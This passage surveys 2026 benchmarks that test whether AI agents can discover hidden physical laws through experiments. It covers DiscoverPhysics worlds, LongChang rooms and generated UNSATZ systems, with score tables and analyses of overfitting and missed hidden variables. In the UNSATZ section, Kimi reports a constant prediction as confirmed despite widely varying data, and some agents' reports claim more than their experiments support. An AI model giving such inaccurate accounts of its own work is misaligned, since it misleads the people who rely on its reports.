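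*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats a closely related failure as a separate error type, in which the agent recognises that evidence conflicts with its hypothesis but keeps the hypothesis anyway. Opus 4.7 instead attributed the excess to noise, so it never counted the excess as a conflict.

### Missing particles and hidden differences

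In three_species every source is on the list, and the remedy is to widen the model by giving each listed particle its own coupling. In dark_matter the same step would improve the fit but lead to a false discovery. If a hidden source lies 0.5 from a visible particle, distant probes respond to the pair as if it were one particle of strength 2. An agent that fits separate couplings would conclude that the visible particles come in strong and weak kinds.

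The agent could catch the mistake by measuring the same particle from different distances. When the visible particle lies between the probe and the hidden source, its apparent strength is 1 + r/(r + 0.5), where r is the probe's distance from the visible particle. This is about 1.95 at r = 10 but only 1.17 at r = 0.1, whereas a real difference in coupling would give the same value at both distances. The residuals also have to be examined differently in the two worlds. Sorting them by particle reveals the kinds of particle in three_species, but in dark_matter the agent has to plot them by position, including positions where it sees no particles.

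Newer agents may have done better on dark_matter, but the published scores don't show whether they did. Yu and colleagues ran Gemini 3.7 Flash on the 11 public worlds, which include dark_matter. It solved two of them in three attempts with a standard agent and four with their scaffold, but they do not say which ones. Zhao and colleagues also give no separate result for dark_matter.

Zhao and colleagues' scaffold, EvoSCM, lets the agent add a latent variable to a hypothesis when predictions fail, and they give hidden source locations as an example. But under its instructions, the agent should prefer changing parameters and formulas, and add variables only when the evidence requires it. An agent that follows this order would try a stronger visible coupling (a parameter change) and a harmonic trap (a formula change) before a hidden source. EvoSCM also checks each revision against all earlier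 experiments, which could rule out both substitutes, provided that some of those experiments placed probes close to the sources.

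## Forces that change with time, distance or past events

An agent can see every source of force and still submit the wrong law, because a simple law that fits its tests may fail at later times, at other distances, or after an event that the agent never caused. This can happen in three public DiscoverPhysics worlds, called oscillator, extra_dimensions and fractional. Each contains only a fixed source and one moving probe. The agent sets the source's strength p₁, the probe's inertia p₂ and the probe's starting conditions.

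### An attraction that turns into repulsion

In the oscillator world, the probe accelerates toward the source at

a = 0.8 (p₁/p₂) cos(πt/2) / r

where t is time and r is distance. The source attracts the probe until t = 1, repels it until t = 3, then attracts it again. Most models found this world the hardest of all, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did well, and one GPT-5.5 run recovered the law exactly.

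Wiemann and colleagues compare two Opus 4.7 runs that differed only in random seed. Both began with a broad sweep of positions and times. In one run, the agent noticed that the probes' velocities rose and fell, so it measured over much longer times in the second round. It concluded in the third round that the force depends on time, checked this with a fit, and submitted the correct law after the fourth round.

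In the other run, the early motion looked like motion under a static 1/r force, and the agent switched to measuring at very short times. In the third round it requested a fit, which failed with an error. It then measured at even shorter times and submitted the static law in the fifth of sixteen possible rounds.

The following calculation, which is not from Wiemann and colleagues, shows why the second agent grew more confident. It assumes a probe released at rest at r = 5, with p₁ = p₂ = 1.

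| Time after release | True speed toward the source | Static law's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0159 | 0.0160 |
| 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

At t = 0.1 the two differ by only 0.4%, and halving the measurement time reduces the relative difference by about three quarters. Each move to shorter times therefore made the wrong law fit better.

Measuring soon after release is often good practice because it gives the force at a known point. In dark_matter, it would have helped expose the hidden sources. But it gives the force at only one moment, so an agent that relies on it also has to repeat the measurement later. The simulator accepts an optional start time for each experiment. If the agent can set it in this world, releasing the same probe at t = 2 instead of t = 0 would settle the question, because the probe would move away from the source.

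Newer models still miss the oscillation at times. Chandra and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5, without memory of earlier runs, averaged an explanation score of 0.52 in this world. The score rose to 0.85 when the model was given a list of skills that another model had distilled from earlier runs, and to 0.82 when it was given records of similar past runs. The hidden law was the same every time, so the improvement may come from better experimental habits or from a remembered answer.

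### A force with two different ranges

The particles in extra_dimensions move on a plane, but the force also spreads into a third dimension that forms a small loop. Near the source, the force spreads in all three dimensions and falls as 1/r². Much farther away, it can spread only across the plane and falls as 1/r. In the standard formula for a loop of length L, the two forms are equal at r = L/2. An inverse-square law that is accurate near the source therefore underestimates the force far away by a factor of 2r/L, which is 10 at r = 5L.

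Wiemann and colleagues list this world among those that even the strongest models failed to solve. They print a submission by gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model with downloadable weights. It combined a single inverse-square pull with a drag proportional to the probe's speed, although the world has no drag, and it swapped the roles of p₁ and p₂. Its mean squared error was 4.0, a typical miss of two units of length, and its explanation scored 0.2.

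A drag term can seem reasonable if the agent has fitted the strength of its inverse-square law to measurements made close to the source. The real pull at long range is stronger than this law predicts, so a probe moving outward slows more than expected, as it would under drag. But the probe also speeds up more than expected on the way back, which drag cannot explain. An agent could distinguish drag from a stronger long-range pull by throwing a probe outward and comparing its outward and return speeds at the same distance. The speeds are equal under any static central force, whereas drag makes the return speed lower.

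The evaluators' final fit also gave little evidence for the drag. It cut the drag coefficient from the agent's starting value of 0.09 to 0.011 and reduced the error on the agent's own data by only 7%. The agent could have run this fit itself before submitting.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong class

Two kinds of force law can be almost indistinguishable over a limited range of distances. In the yukawa world, where the force fades exponentially with distance, the model DeepSeek-R1 submitted a plain power law, 1/r^1.5, in one run. The table compares this law with the true force, which has a length scale of 2, after scaling both to equal 1 at r = 1.

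| Distance r | True force | 1/r^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.363 | 0.354 |
| 4 | 0.084 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.0075 | 0.044 |

Between r = 1 and r = 2, the two laws differ by at most a few per cent, which 5% noise in the positions could easily hide. At r = 8, the power law gives a force almost six times too strong. An agent that measured only between 1 and 2 would have no good reason to prefer either class, however many readings it took.

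The fractional world is harder to interpret. Qwen3.5's inverse-square law passed the prediction test there with an error of 0.0005 but earned only half marks for explanation. The world's field obeys a fractional Laplacian, which generalises the operator behind ordinary gravity and includes a number α that sets how the force weakens with distance. In two dimensions the force falls as 1/r^(3−2α), so α = 1 gives the ordinary 1/r and α = 1/2 gives exactly 1/r².

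The judge faulted the submission for missing the operator and a slower decay with distance. If the decay is slower, the test must have covered too narrow a range of distances to reveal the difference, or used probes that the force barely affected. With α = 3/4, for example, the true force falls as 1/r^1.5. An inverse-square law that matches it at r = 1 is only 5% too weak at r = 1.1, but 50% too weak at r = 4.

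α could also be 1/2, in which case the submitted force was exactly right and only the explanation was inadequate. Wiemann and colleagues report neither α nor the distances used in the test. The judge's reasoning does not settle the question either, because the judge took 1/r² to be the force that the ordinary operator gives in two dimensions, when that force is 1/r.

An evaluator can find out how demanding a test is by running laws known to be wrong through it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example. One common test of a simplified description of a system checks whether the description's variables predict their own future values. A description that maps every state to zero passed this test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, because its future value is always zero. It failed a second test, which checked whether the description preserved chosen measurements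 of the original system, on all 129.

That trick would not work in DiscoverPhysics, because a submitted law must predict the particles' actual positions. But running 1/r and 1/r^1.5 laws through the fractional world's test would show whether an error of 0.0005 is good evidence for the exponent. If they also passed, the test could not have identified the exponent.

### Fifteen rooms and no assigned question

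DiscoverPhysics gives agents cues that they have to find a law and that it may be unfamiliar. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes both cues. Its system, LongChang, places an agent in a simulated room with movable balls and boxes. The agent can push, throw, hold and release objects, wait, or build its own apparatus. Its opening instruction is "Explore freely and report what you learn." One of the 15 rooms follows ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 has one altered law.

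Several of the altered laws depend on time, speed or earlier events, so an agent could run many sensible tests without noticing them.

| Room | Altered law | Tests that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillating gravity | Gravity rises and falls by 30% in a six-second cycle | Drops that all start at the same point in the cycle |
| High-speed braking | Extra braking acts on some objects above a speed of 2.5 | Gentle pushes |
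| Third-contact jump | Every third separate contact between the red and blue balls throws both upward | One or two collisions |
| Velocity copy | The green ball takes on red's launch velocity 12 seconds after each launch of red | Watching for less than 12 seconds |
| Northward force | A force drives red north, but pauses for 10 seconds after a push or throw of any object | Pushing something every few seconds |

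In the last room, experimenting temporarily switches off the force. GPT-6-Astra saw the red ball stop after a push and at first inferred that no lasting force acted on it, then corrected itself when the ball moved again. Yang and colleagues describe a run in which the red ball began to move while the agent was holding the blue one. GPT-6-Astra postponed a planned collision test, timed the delay, and checked whether pushing the blue ball also restarted the pause. Gemini 3.7 Flash started from the same state and saw motion resume in a similar way, but carried on with its original plan.

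### Correct laws and supported laws

Another model, GPT-6.1-Sol, judged whether each report was correct and whether it was supported. A report is correct if it identifies the altered law, including the objects it applies to, its conditions and its triggers. It is supported if the recorded experiments justify every claim at the stated level of certainty. A lucky guess can be correct without being supported, and a report that describes only ordinary observations can pass the second check even though it omits the law. Yang and colleagues count a discovery only when a report passes both checks.

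GPT-6-Astra made discoveries in 16.7% of its runs in the altered rooms, and the other eleven models made none. The table gives the results for five of the twelve.

| Model | Correct | Supported | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 38.1% | 0% |

GPT-6-Astra usually failed by reporting only part of a law. For instance, in a room where red balls attract one another, one report established the attraction between the balls the model had tested, but not how the force changes with distance or whether it acts on other red balls.

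Claude Opus 5 identified nearly as many laws as GPT-6-Astra, so the gap between them comes almost entirely from the support check. That check covers every claim, so a longer report has more ways to fail, and Opus 5 explored for an average of 86 turns, compared with 39 for GPT-6-Astra. The judge also comes from the same company as GPT-6-Astra, and no human checked its verdicts. Opus 5's score of zero is evidence that its reports claimed more than its experiments established, not that it found nothing.

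GPT-6-Astra's better runs included experiments whose results would differ under rival laws. In one room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided and changed back when they collided again. The balls might have been swapping colours, or each might have been flipping between red and blue. GPT-6-Astra collided two red balls, and both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

Laws with more than one condition were harder to find. Yang and colleagues had a model design three new rooms based on the northward force. The first replaced that force with a repulsion between red and blue balls that pauses in the same way, the second added a region of the floor that blocks the force, and the third combined the force with the velocity copy. GPT-6-Astra had solved the original northward-force room in 33.3% of runs and the velocity-copy room in 66.7%, but it solved none of the new rooms.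 In the repulsion room, it found that the balls repel each other but missed the pause. All its reports on the three new rooms passed the support check.

### Hints, longer runs and tools

Yang and colleagues also changed the conditions under which GPT-6-Astra explored.

| Condition | Runs with a discovery |
|---|---|
| Free exploration, up to 100 turns | 16.7% |
| Told to look for altered laws and given a clue | 28.6% |
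| Free exploration, up to 500 turns | 14.3% |
| Free exploration, no tool building | 4.8% |

The guided agent found more laws in fewer turns, an average of 31 instead of 39. Its prompt raised the possibility of unusual laws and also gave a clue specific to the room, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain would remain without the clue.

Raising the limit to 500 turns made no difference because the agent stopped after about 40 turns either way. For other models, taking more turns was not enough by itself. Grok 4.7 used 85 turns on average and discovered nothing.

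Building tools let GPT-6-Astra make measurements that it could not make by pushing and throwing. In the northward-force room, it built a weighing platform, watched the red ball drift off, and rebuilt the platform with walls. Yang and colleagues compared runs with and without access to construction, so their result does not measure the value of the tools the agent actually built.

These differences rest on few runs. The published percentages are consistent with three runs in each of the 14 altered rooms, or 42 in all. The four results would then be 7, 12, 6 and 2 discoveries. Chance could plausibly explain the gaps between 7 and 12 and between 7 and 2.

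### False discoveries in an ordinary room

In dark_matter, Opus 4.7 dismissed a real effect as noise. The room with ordinary physics tests for the opposite error. Across the twelve models, the judge rejected 13 of 36 reports on this room (36.1%) because they claimed an altered law that did not exist or gave an unsupported explanation of ordinary behaviour.

DeepSeek-Flash, for example, gave a ball equal pushes on and off a grey floor tile. The ball travelled farther on the tile, and the agent concluded that the tile had lower friction, but the tile was only decoration. The ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the result. Starting the ball from rest each time would have made the comparison fair.

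The judge rejected all three reports from GLM-5.3 and all three from Kimi-K3, but none from GPT-6-Astra, Claude Opus 5 or three other models. GPT-6-Astra's record shows that an agent can find altered laws without also reporting ones that don't exist, although three reports are too few to establish a low error rate.

None of these agents was told to look for unusual physics. Urging them to suspect hidden structure would probably produce more false claims, but Yang and colleagues give no results for the ordinary room under guidance. They also told the guided agents that there might be no altered law. The risk of false claims is small in LongChang because 14 of the 15 rooms have an altered law.

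False claims could easily outnumber discoveries where altered laws are rare. Suppose that 10 of 100 systems hide an unusual law, and that an agent finds it in 28.6% of those and makes a false or unsupported claim about 36.1% of the rest. It would make about 3 discoveries and 32 false or unsupported claims. No model in the study had both rates, but even if the agent's false-claim rate were 5%, it would still make more such claims than discoveries.

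## Generated systems with unrecorded variables

DiscoverPhysics and LongChang use hand-written worlds, so each benchmark has at most a few dozen. UNSATZ, a benchmark from November 2026, generates its worlds by computer. Ji and colleagues ran nine models on 80 worlds from 20 domains, including ecology, chemical reactions, networks, waves and random processes.

### Priced experiments and one shared fitter

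A generator uses a private random seed to write each world in a small modelling language. The agent states its hypotheses in the same language, so it can always express the correct one. The prompt gives the agent a list of the measured signals and a warning that some may be uninformative. It doesn't give the equations, the noise level or the number of latent variables.

The agent buys experiments from a fixed budget. These are the prices in one ecology world, where the budget is 243 units.

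| Experiment | Price | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 2 | Typical behaviour |
| Chosen starting populations | 3 | Dependence on the starting point |
| Sudden addition to one population | 6 | How a disturbance spreads and fades |
| One population held fixed | 8 | How that population affects the other |
| Changed feed rate | 10 | The effect of the input |
| Wider starting range, up to three times as long | 14 | Saturation and slow depletion |
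| Assay | 15 | The exact value of one latent variable at one moment |

If the agent requests an assay of a third latent variable in a world with two, it gets no result but still uses some of its budget. It can therefore use assays to find out how many latent variables there are, as well as their values.

The same fitter estimates every program's coefficients by least squares, starting from six different guesses. A program may have up to 16 coefficients, including the starting values of its latent variables. Fits don't count against any budget, and each one gives the agent the coefficients, the overall training error and the error on each experiment.

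Ji and colleagues score only the last program the agent submits. They test it under conditions outside the ordinary ranges, under interventions that include some unavailable to the agent, and in runs up to ten times the standard length. The program's root-mean-square error, divided by roughly the standard deviation of the signal, must be below 0.1 in the worst of these groups. DiscoverPhysics applies the same threshold to squared error, so UNSATZ is much stricter. For worlds with random behaviour, Ji and colleagues compare distributions of outcomes instead.

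Each budget was 2.5 to 4 times the cost of the cheapest trial set of experiments that allowed the true program to pass when fitted to their results. These fits started from the true coefficients, an advantage no agent has.

### Two populations that compete through two resources

In the ecology world priced above, the agent measures two populations and controls a nutrient feed. The populations never affect each other directly. Each grows on its own unrecorded resource, and each depletes the resource that the other needs. A simplified version for the second population, x₂, and its resource, z₂, is

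dx₂/dt = x₂(z₂ − m)

dz₂/dt = u − (h + cx₁)z₂

where u is the feed rate, m is the loss rate of the population, h is the turnover of the resource, and c is the rate at which the first population, x₁, depletes it. The equations for x₁ and its resource have the same form with the populations exchanged.

The two measured curves look like ordinary competition, in which a large x₁ directly slows the growth of x₂. Adding an amount Δ to x₁ and watching x₂ closely would distinguish direct competition from an effect that acts through a resource. Under direct competition of strength b, the growth rate of x₂ drops at once by bΔ, so after a short time τ the logarithm of x₂ is lower by bΔτ. If x₁ acts through a resource, the growth rate drops only as the resource runs down, and the logarithm is lower by cΔz₂τ²/2. Doubling τ would therefore double the drop in the logarithm under direct competition, but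 quadruple it if a resource is involved.

GPT 6 Astra used 242 of its 243 units on this world. It ran 18 experiments and seven assays, which took 105 units, and requested 32 fits. After the assays established that there were exactly two latent variables, it fitted one-resource and two-resource models side by side as new results came in. Its final model passed with an error of 0.091.

GPT 6 Astra's equations still get the interactions wrong, because they have both populations depleting both resources. Claude Fable 5.1, GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max also solved this world, and Qwen had the lowest error, 0.066. The other five models had errors from 0.17 to 0.72.

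### Scores of the nine models

Each model had one run per world, at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | All worlds (80) | Changing over time (36) | Spatial (12) | Static or causal (16) | Random (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 48 | 18 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 24 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
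| GLM 5.3 | 22 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 18 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The top two models' lead is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT 6 Astra solved 12 worlds that Claude Fable 5.1 did not, and missed two that Claude Fable 5.1 solved. The other seven models do not differ significantly from one another. Of the 80 worlds, 54 were solved by at least one model.

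Ji and colleagues also ran nine older methods of equation search and neural modelling on the 64 worlds without random behaviour. These methods could not choose experiments, but one of their datasets was the one GPT 6 Astra had collected. Together the nine methods solved 14 worlds, against 39 for GPT 6 Astra and 31 for Claude Fable 5.1. The agents' whole advantage came from systems that change over time or space. On static and causal worlds, the older methods together solved 10 of 16, one more than either leading model.

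### Whether the form or the data was missing

DeepSeek and Kimi used 90% of their experiment budgets on average, close to GPT 6 Astra's 93%, but solved little more than a third as many worlds. To find out whether these and the other models had run the wrong experiments, Ji and colleagues fitted the true program, with its coefficients left free, to the data from each run.

| Result of fitting the true form | 490 failed runs | 230 solved runs |
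|---|---|---|
| Passes from random starting guesses | 268 (55%) | 140 (61%) |
| Passes only when the fit starts at the true coefficients | 180 (37%) | 84 (37%) |
| The data do not determine the coefficients | 42 (9%) | 6 (3%) |

The agents that failed had therefore collected data almost as informative as the successful agents' data. In over half of the failed runs, the true form would have passed without help.

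Swapping experimental data between agents supports the same conclusion. In worlds that GPT 6 Astra had solved, its final form passed in 193 of 210 cases when fitted to a failing agent's experiments. The failing agents' forms, fitted to GPT 6 Astra's experiments, passed in only 11 of 197. The first figure partly reflects selection, since GPT 6 Astra's forms had already passed once. The second is more informative, because it means better data would rarely have made the failing agents' forms pass.

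But better data might have led the agent to another form. Even when data is good enough to estimate the coefficients of a known law, several wrong laws may fit it equally well. Among the failing models that ran properly on non-random worlds, 163 of 321 matched their own data to within a tenth of the signal's spread. Those agents had little sign that anything was wrong, and the swap doesn't show what they would have proposed after seeing different experiments. The other 158 models didn't match even their own data that closely, and neither did most of the failing Modelica models.

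The 37% of failed runs in the table's middle row also call for caution, because an agent in those runs could have written exactly the right form and dropped it when the random starting guesses gave a poor fit. An agent may supply its own starting guess, and assays can help it choose one, but it has to suspect that the starting guesses, rather than the form, caused the poor fit.

Ji and colleagues checked whether a more thorough fitter would change the outcome. They refitted 248 failing final models with 24 starting guesses and a longer search, and none passed. The standard fitter therefore wasn't why the submitted forms failed, but it could still have led agents to abandon correct forms they may have tried. Ji and colleagues also fitted the true form on 40 worlds, using well-designed experiments. It passed on 24 with the standard fitter and 26 with the more thorough one when the fits started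 from random guesses, and on all 40 when they started from the true coefficients. Checking all 35,917 programs that agents fitted or submitted against the true forms would show how often an agent tried the correct form and discarded it, as agents did in two three_species runs when they dropped separate couplings.

### Hidden variables and kinds of system

In worlds that change over time or space, agents succeeded in 71% of runs without hidden variables and 23% of runs with them, which at first suggests that they are the main obstacle. These figures exclude the networks, in which every node is measured.

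However, the two groups contain different kinds of system. The breakdown below combines Ji and colleagues' totals for each domain with their counts for worlds with latent variables.

| Kind of world | No latent variables | At least one latent variable |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed or spatial systems | 95 of 117 runs (81%) | 24 of 27 (89%) |
| Other differential equations and step-by-step maps | 1 of 18 (6%) | 19 of 162 (12%) |
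| Both | 96 of 135 (71%) | 43 of 189 (23%) |

Within each kind of world, agents did slightly better when a variable was hidden. The overall drop from 71% to 23% arises because most worlds without hidden variables are delayed or spatial systems, which agents found easy, and most worlds with them are not. The drop therefore can't be taken as the effect of hiding a variable. But two of the four groups contain only two and three worlds, so the breakdown isn't evidence that hidden variables help.

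A direct experiment gives a better estimate of that loss. Ji and colleagues took the 18 worlds in the second row that have latent variables, recorded every latent variable as an extra signal, and changed nothing else. They tested four models on both versions.

| Model | Solved with variables hidden | Solved with variables recorded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 5 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
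| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 0 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| All four | 8 of 72 | 17 of 72 |

Recording the hidden variables doubled the number of successes, but 55 of the 72 runs still failed when the agent could see every variable. An agent with a full record of a resource no longer has to guess that the resource exists, but it still has to work out what replenishes it, what depletes it, and how growth depends on it.

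### Knowing how many variables there are

The assays lead to the same conclusion. On these 18 worlds, the nine language models bought at least one assay in 122 of 162 runs. In 76 of those, they continued past the last latent variable, which revealed how many there were. Their final models had the true number of latent variables in 69 runs, of which 8 (12%) succeeded. Of the other 93 runs, 11 (also 12%) succeeded.

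In the ecology world, an agent that knows there are two resources must still work out how they interact with the two populations. Each resource might feed either or both populations, and either or both might deplete it. That makes nine possible roles for one resource and 45 different pairs of roles for two. The agent must then decide whether each effect is proportional, saturates or follows some other curve.

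The UNSATZ runs do not measure whether an agent would think of a hidden variable unprompted, because the list of experiments includes one for reading latent variables, which is a strong hint that some may exist. In dark_matter, where the agent has no such option, neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 ever proposed a hidden source. The UNSATZ agents had help with proposing hidden variables, and most of them failed at a later step.

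### The right connections with the wrong equations

Some agents identified every connection in a system and still could not predict it. In one network of twelve measured nodes, GPT 6 Astra and DeepSeek both found all sixteen directed links. For the fourth node, which the fifth and eighth influence, DeepSeek submitted

dx₄/dt = −ax₄ + wu(x₅ + x₈ − 2x₄) + c₄

and GPT 6 Astra submitted

dx₄/dt = ax₄ − bx₄³ + gu[tanh(x₅ − x₄) + k tanh(x₈ − x₄)] + h

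The pull between two nodes grows in proportion to the difference between them in DeepSeek's model, but levels off in GPT 6 Astra's because it follows a tanh function, which never exceeds 1. DeepSeek's model had an error of 0.97, compared with 0.094 for GPT 6 Astra's.

The linear and tanh forms are hard to tell apart near the ordinary starting values, which lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Two nodes then differ by at most 0.4 at the start, where a straight line of slope 1 exceeds tanh by only 5%. The hidden tests start nodes as far as 1.2 from zero on either side, so two nodes can differ by 2.4, where the line is 2.4 times the tanh value. The agent could request runs that started as far out as 0.7, which allows a difference of 1.4, where the line is 58% too high. DeepSeek tried one version with links that level off, but went back to straight lines.

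Finding the true pattern of dependence is still worthwhile. Across all 80 worlds, 47% of final models with that pattern passed, compared with 17% of the rest. But more than half of the models with the right pattern failed, so scoring only the pattern would overrate these agents.

The wrong equations were not always too simple. The final programs had a median of nine fitted coefficients, while the true programs had seven. Of the 99 final programs that used all 16 permitted coefficients, 13% passed, compared with 37% of those that used fewer. In 189 of 717 runs, the agent's first program matched a named textbook law. Most of these agents later abandoned that law, and only 2 of the 34 runs that ended with a nonlinear textbook law passed.

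*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) reports both errors on one hidden system, which combined a restoring force with nonlinear damping. PySR, a program that searches for equations, matched the local data closely but added a needless sine term. Language models without a deliberate strategy for choosing experiments submitted a textbook oscillator that lacked the nonlinear damping.

### Signals that carry no information

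Part of the excess complexity comes from modelling irrelevant signals. Some worlds include one or two extra signals that are mostly noise or that copy a real signal after a delay or transformation. These signals do not count toward the score, and the prompt warns that they may be present, but 115 of 127 final models in such worlds included predictions for at least one of them.

In one ecology world, the third signal was the second population delayed by two measurement intervals. DeepSeek used every latent variable in its four submitted programs to reproduce that delay, and none to represent the resources that controlled the populations.

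Ji and colleagues treat this as a failure to decide what to leave out, but the scoring rule gives agents a reason to include every signal. A program that omits a real signal fails outright, while one that predicts a useless signal only uses more coefficients. An agent unsure about a noisy signal could reasonably predict a constant for it, which uses one coefficient. The count of 115 does not distinguish this precaution from DeepSeek's elaborate imitation.

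### Revisions that fit better and predict worse

DeepSeek's last revision in that ecology world is the one that cut the training error by 76% while the test error rose from 0.29 to 126. The limiting term in the first model was −0.054b³, where b is the second population. The revision replaced it with a term in b² whose sign depends on the feed rate. At the lowest feed rate, the fitted equation was

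db/dt = −0.427b + 0.441b²

The population shrinks when b is below 0.97 and grows without limit when b is above it. None of the low-feed experiments had reached 0.97, but one hidden test started both populations near 7.3.

The agent could have found this fault with one more experiment. It was free to start a low-feed run at b = 1.2, where the revised equation predicts growth at 0.12 per unit of time. A shrinking population would have refuted the equation.

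In 235 of the 510 runs with more than one submission, the final model predicted worse than an earlier one. Ji and colleagues examined 48 of these runs in which both models had been fitted to the same data. In 35 of them, the final model had the lower training error.

This rarely decided the outcome, however. Only 7 of the 720 runs replaced a passing model with a failing one, so choosing perfectly among submitted models would have rescued only those runs. In one of them, Muse Spark 1.3 submitted a model of a random process after 31 experiments and a refitted version of the same form after 44. The first would have passed, but the second failed. Training error misleads agents more seriously when it makes a model with the wrong form look finished, as it did for the 163 failing models that matched their own data well.

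In finance, too, training scores have failed to separate good models from bad. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) compares trading signals developed by four models. All four sets scored between 3.68 and 3.86 on the training period. On a separate test period, the scores of DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 fell by 0.99 and 1.38, while those of two GPT models rose. *From Data to Theory* (Alfred and Sundararaghavan, 2026) found that an agent fitting laws to materials data could return a wrong or incomplete equation with a strong numerical fit, though the study used the older models GPT-4 and GPT-5.

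Setting some data aside for validation helps, but the data can become less reliable as an agent consults them repeatedly. In machine-learning competitions, agents typically use the same validation data to guide their search and to choose their final entry. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which choosing the entry by its test score rather than its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points.

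### Carrying a mechanism to a related world

Ji and colleagues tested whether agents try a mechanism found in one system when they investigate another. They built four sets of three worlds. In each set, the first world and a related world share a piece of an equation, attached to different variables. The third, a control, matches the related world but lacks the shared piece. After an agent had investigated the first world, fresh copies of the agent investigated the other two with no program, the program from the first investigation, or the true program of the first world.

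| Starting point | Related world solved | When the agent had solved the first world | When it had not | Control world solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 4 of 35 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 29 | 1 of 35 |
| Its own program | 6 of 35 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 29 | 0 of 35 |
| The true program | 10 of 36 | 3 of 6 | 7 of 30 | 2 of 36 |

Agents that had a correct program, either their own or the true one, solved the related world in 15 of 42 runs, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. This difference did not appear on the control world, so the benefit came from the shared mechanism and not just from seeing a well-written example.

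An agent's own failed program did not help, so a series of investigations can build on earlier results only to a limited extent unless each result is checked. Even with a correct program, agents failed in 27 of 42 runs. They still had to recognise where the old mechanism acted among new variables and write the rest of the equations themselves.

### Passing programs that differ from the true one

Of the 230 final programs that passed, only six contained the same terms as the true program. Another 171 had the right pattern of dependence but different terms, and 25 had a different number of latent variables. Like most of the passing programs, GPT 6 Astra's ecology model differs from the true program, in its case by having extra links between populations and resources.

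Some of these programs may be exactly equivalent to the truth, but many are approximations. If Ji and colleagues had required an error below 0.02 instead of 0.1, half of the 230 runs would have failed, and GPT 6 Astra would have solved 30 worlds instead of 48. The ranking of the top two would not have changed.

Scoring predictions alone is defensible, and DiscoverPhysics, which also grades a written explanation, has to use a language model as judge. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that proposes new forms of model when predictions fail. Murphy also scores predictions, on the grounds that different latent models can predict similar results even under intervention, so there may be no unique mechanism to recover.

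A model that predicts well can still be physically impossible. One agent in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* modelled a battery driving a motor. The model matched every measurement to within 1.03 times the noise and passed five experiments the agent had never seen, but it had 31.4 kJ of electrical energy going in and 59.2 kJ of mechanical energy coming out. A single physical constant links a motor's voltage to its speed and its torque to its current, but the agent had fitted it as two separate numbers. Other parameters shifted to compensate, so more measurements of the same kind could not have revealed the error, but comparing the energy going in with the energy coming out did.

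### A supplied language and no code

UNSATZ gives agents the modelling language, including a short list of building blocks such as powers, saturating curves and thresholds. The correct model is always some combination of these. An agent therefore always has the concepts it needs, unlike astronomers studying Mercury in 1859. The generator also combines the blocks largely at random, so success rates may differ on natural systems, whose laws tend to be more orderly.

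The language caused some of the failures. In one world, the agent measured the intensity of light under four adjustable settings. Kimi and DeepSeek omitted the lines that connect those settings to the program, so their models predicted the same intensity every time. Kimi attributed this to the fitter and reported its constant prediction as confirmed, although the measured intensities ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. Claude Fable 5.1 initially made the same mistake, but it found the missing lines by trying a minimal example and cut its training error from 0.83 to 0.014. Such mistakes explain little of the gap between language models. The two best language models together solved 52 more worlds than the two worst, and at most eight of those could be due to missing submissions or omitted signals.

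Agents also could not run their own code. They saw the error on each experiment but no plot or list of residuals, which makes it harder to notice that a model fails late in a run or only when a population is large. They could still have tested a model on new data by writing the fitted coefficients into the program as constants, holding any latent starting values in place with narrow bounds, requesting a new experiment, and then requesting another fit. The fitter would have had nothing left to adjust, so its error on the new experiment would have been a held-out test. Ji and colleagues conclude that testing models under conditions where they could fail, instead of the conditions they were fitted to, would have caught both the inadequate equations and the bad revisions.

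Access to code might not have changed the results much. The agents that built Modelica models wrote their own optimisers and ran their own simulations, and many still delivered models that did not fit their own data. *NewtonBench* (2025) found that a code interpreter could hinder the stronger models of its time. Running the same UNSATZ worlds with and without code would show how much of the agents' difficulty comes from not having it.

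## Drone designs under hidden weather and hidden zones

The worlds described so far hid variables, but their records of everything else were fair samples. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026), a benchmark, hides variables and also distorts the sample. The agent plays a drone designer who sets the protection of seven parts (engine, wing, body, cockpit, antenna, camera and gun), each from 0 to 50. It has 200 drones and up to ten deployments for experiments. It learns how many drones survive each deployment but sees damage only on those that return. It then submits a report and one final design, which the evaluators test on 1,000 drones.

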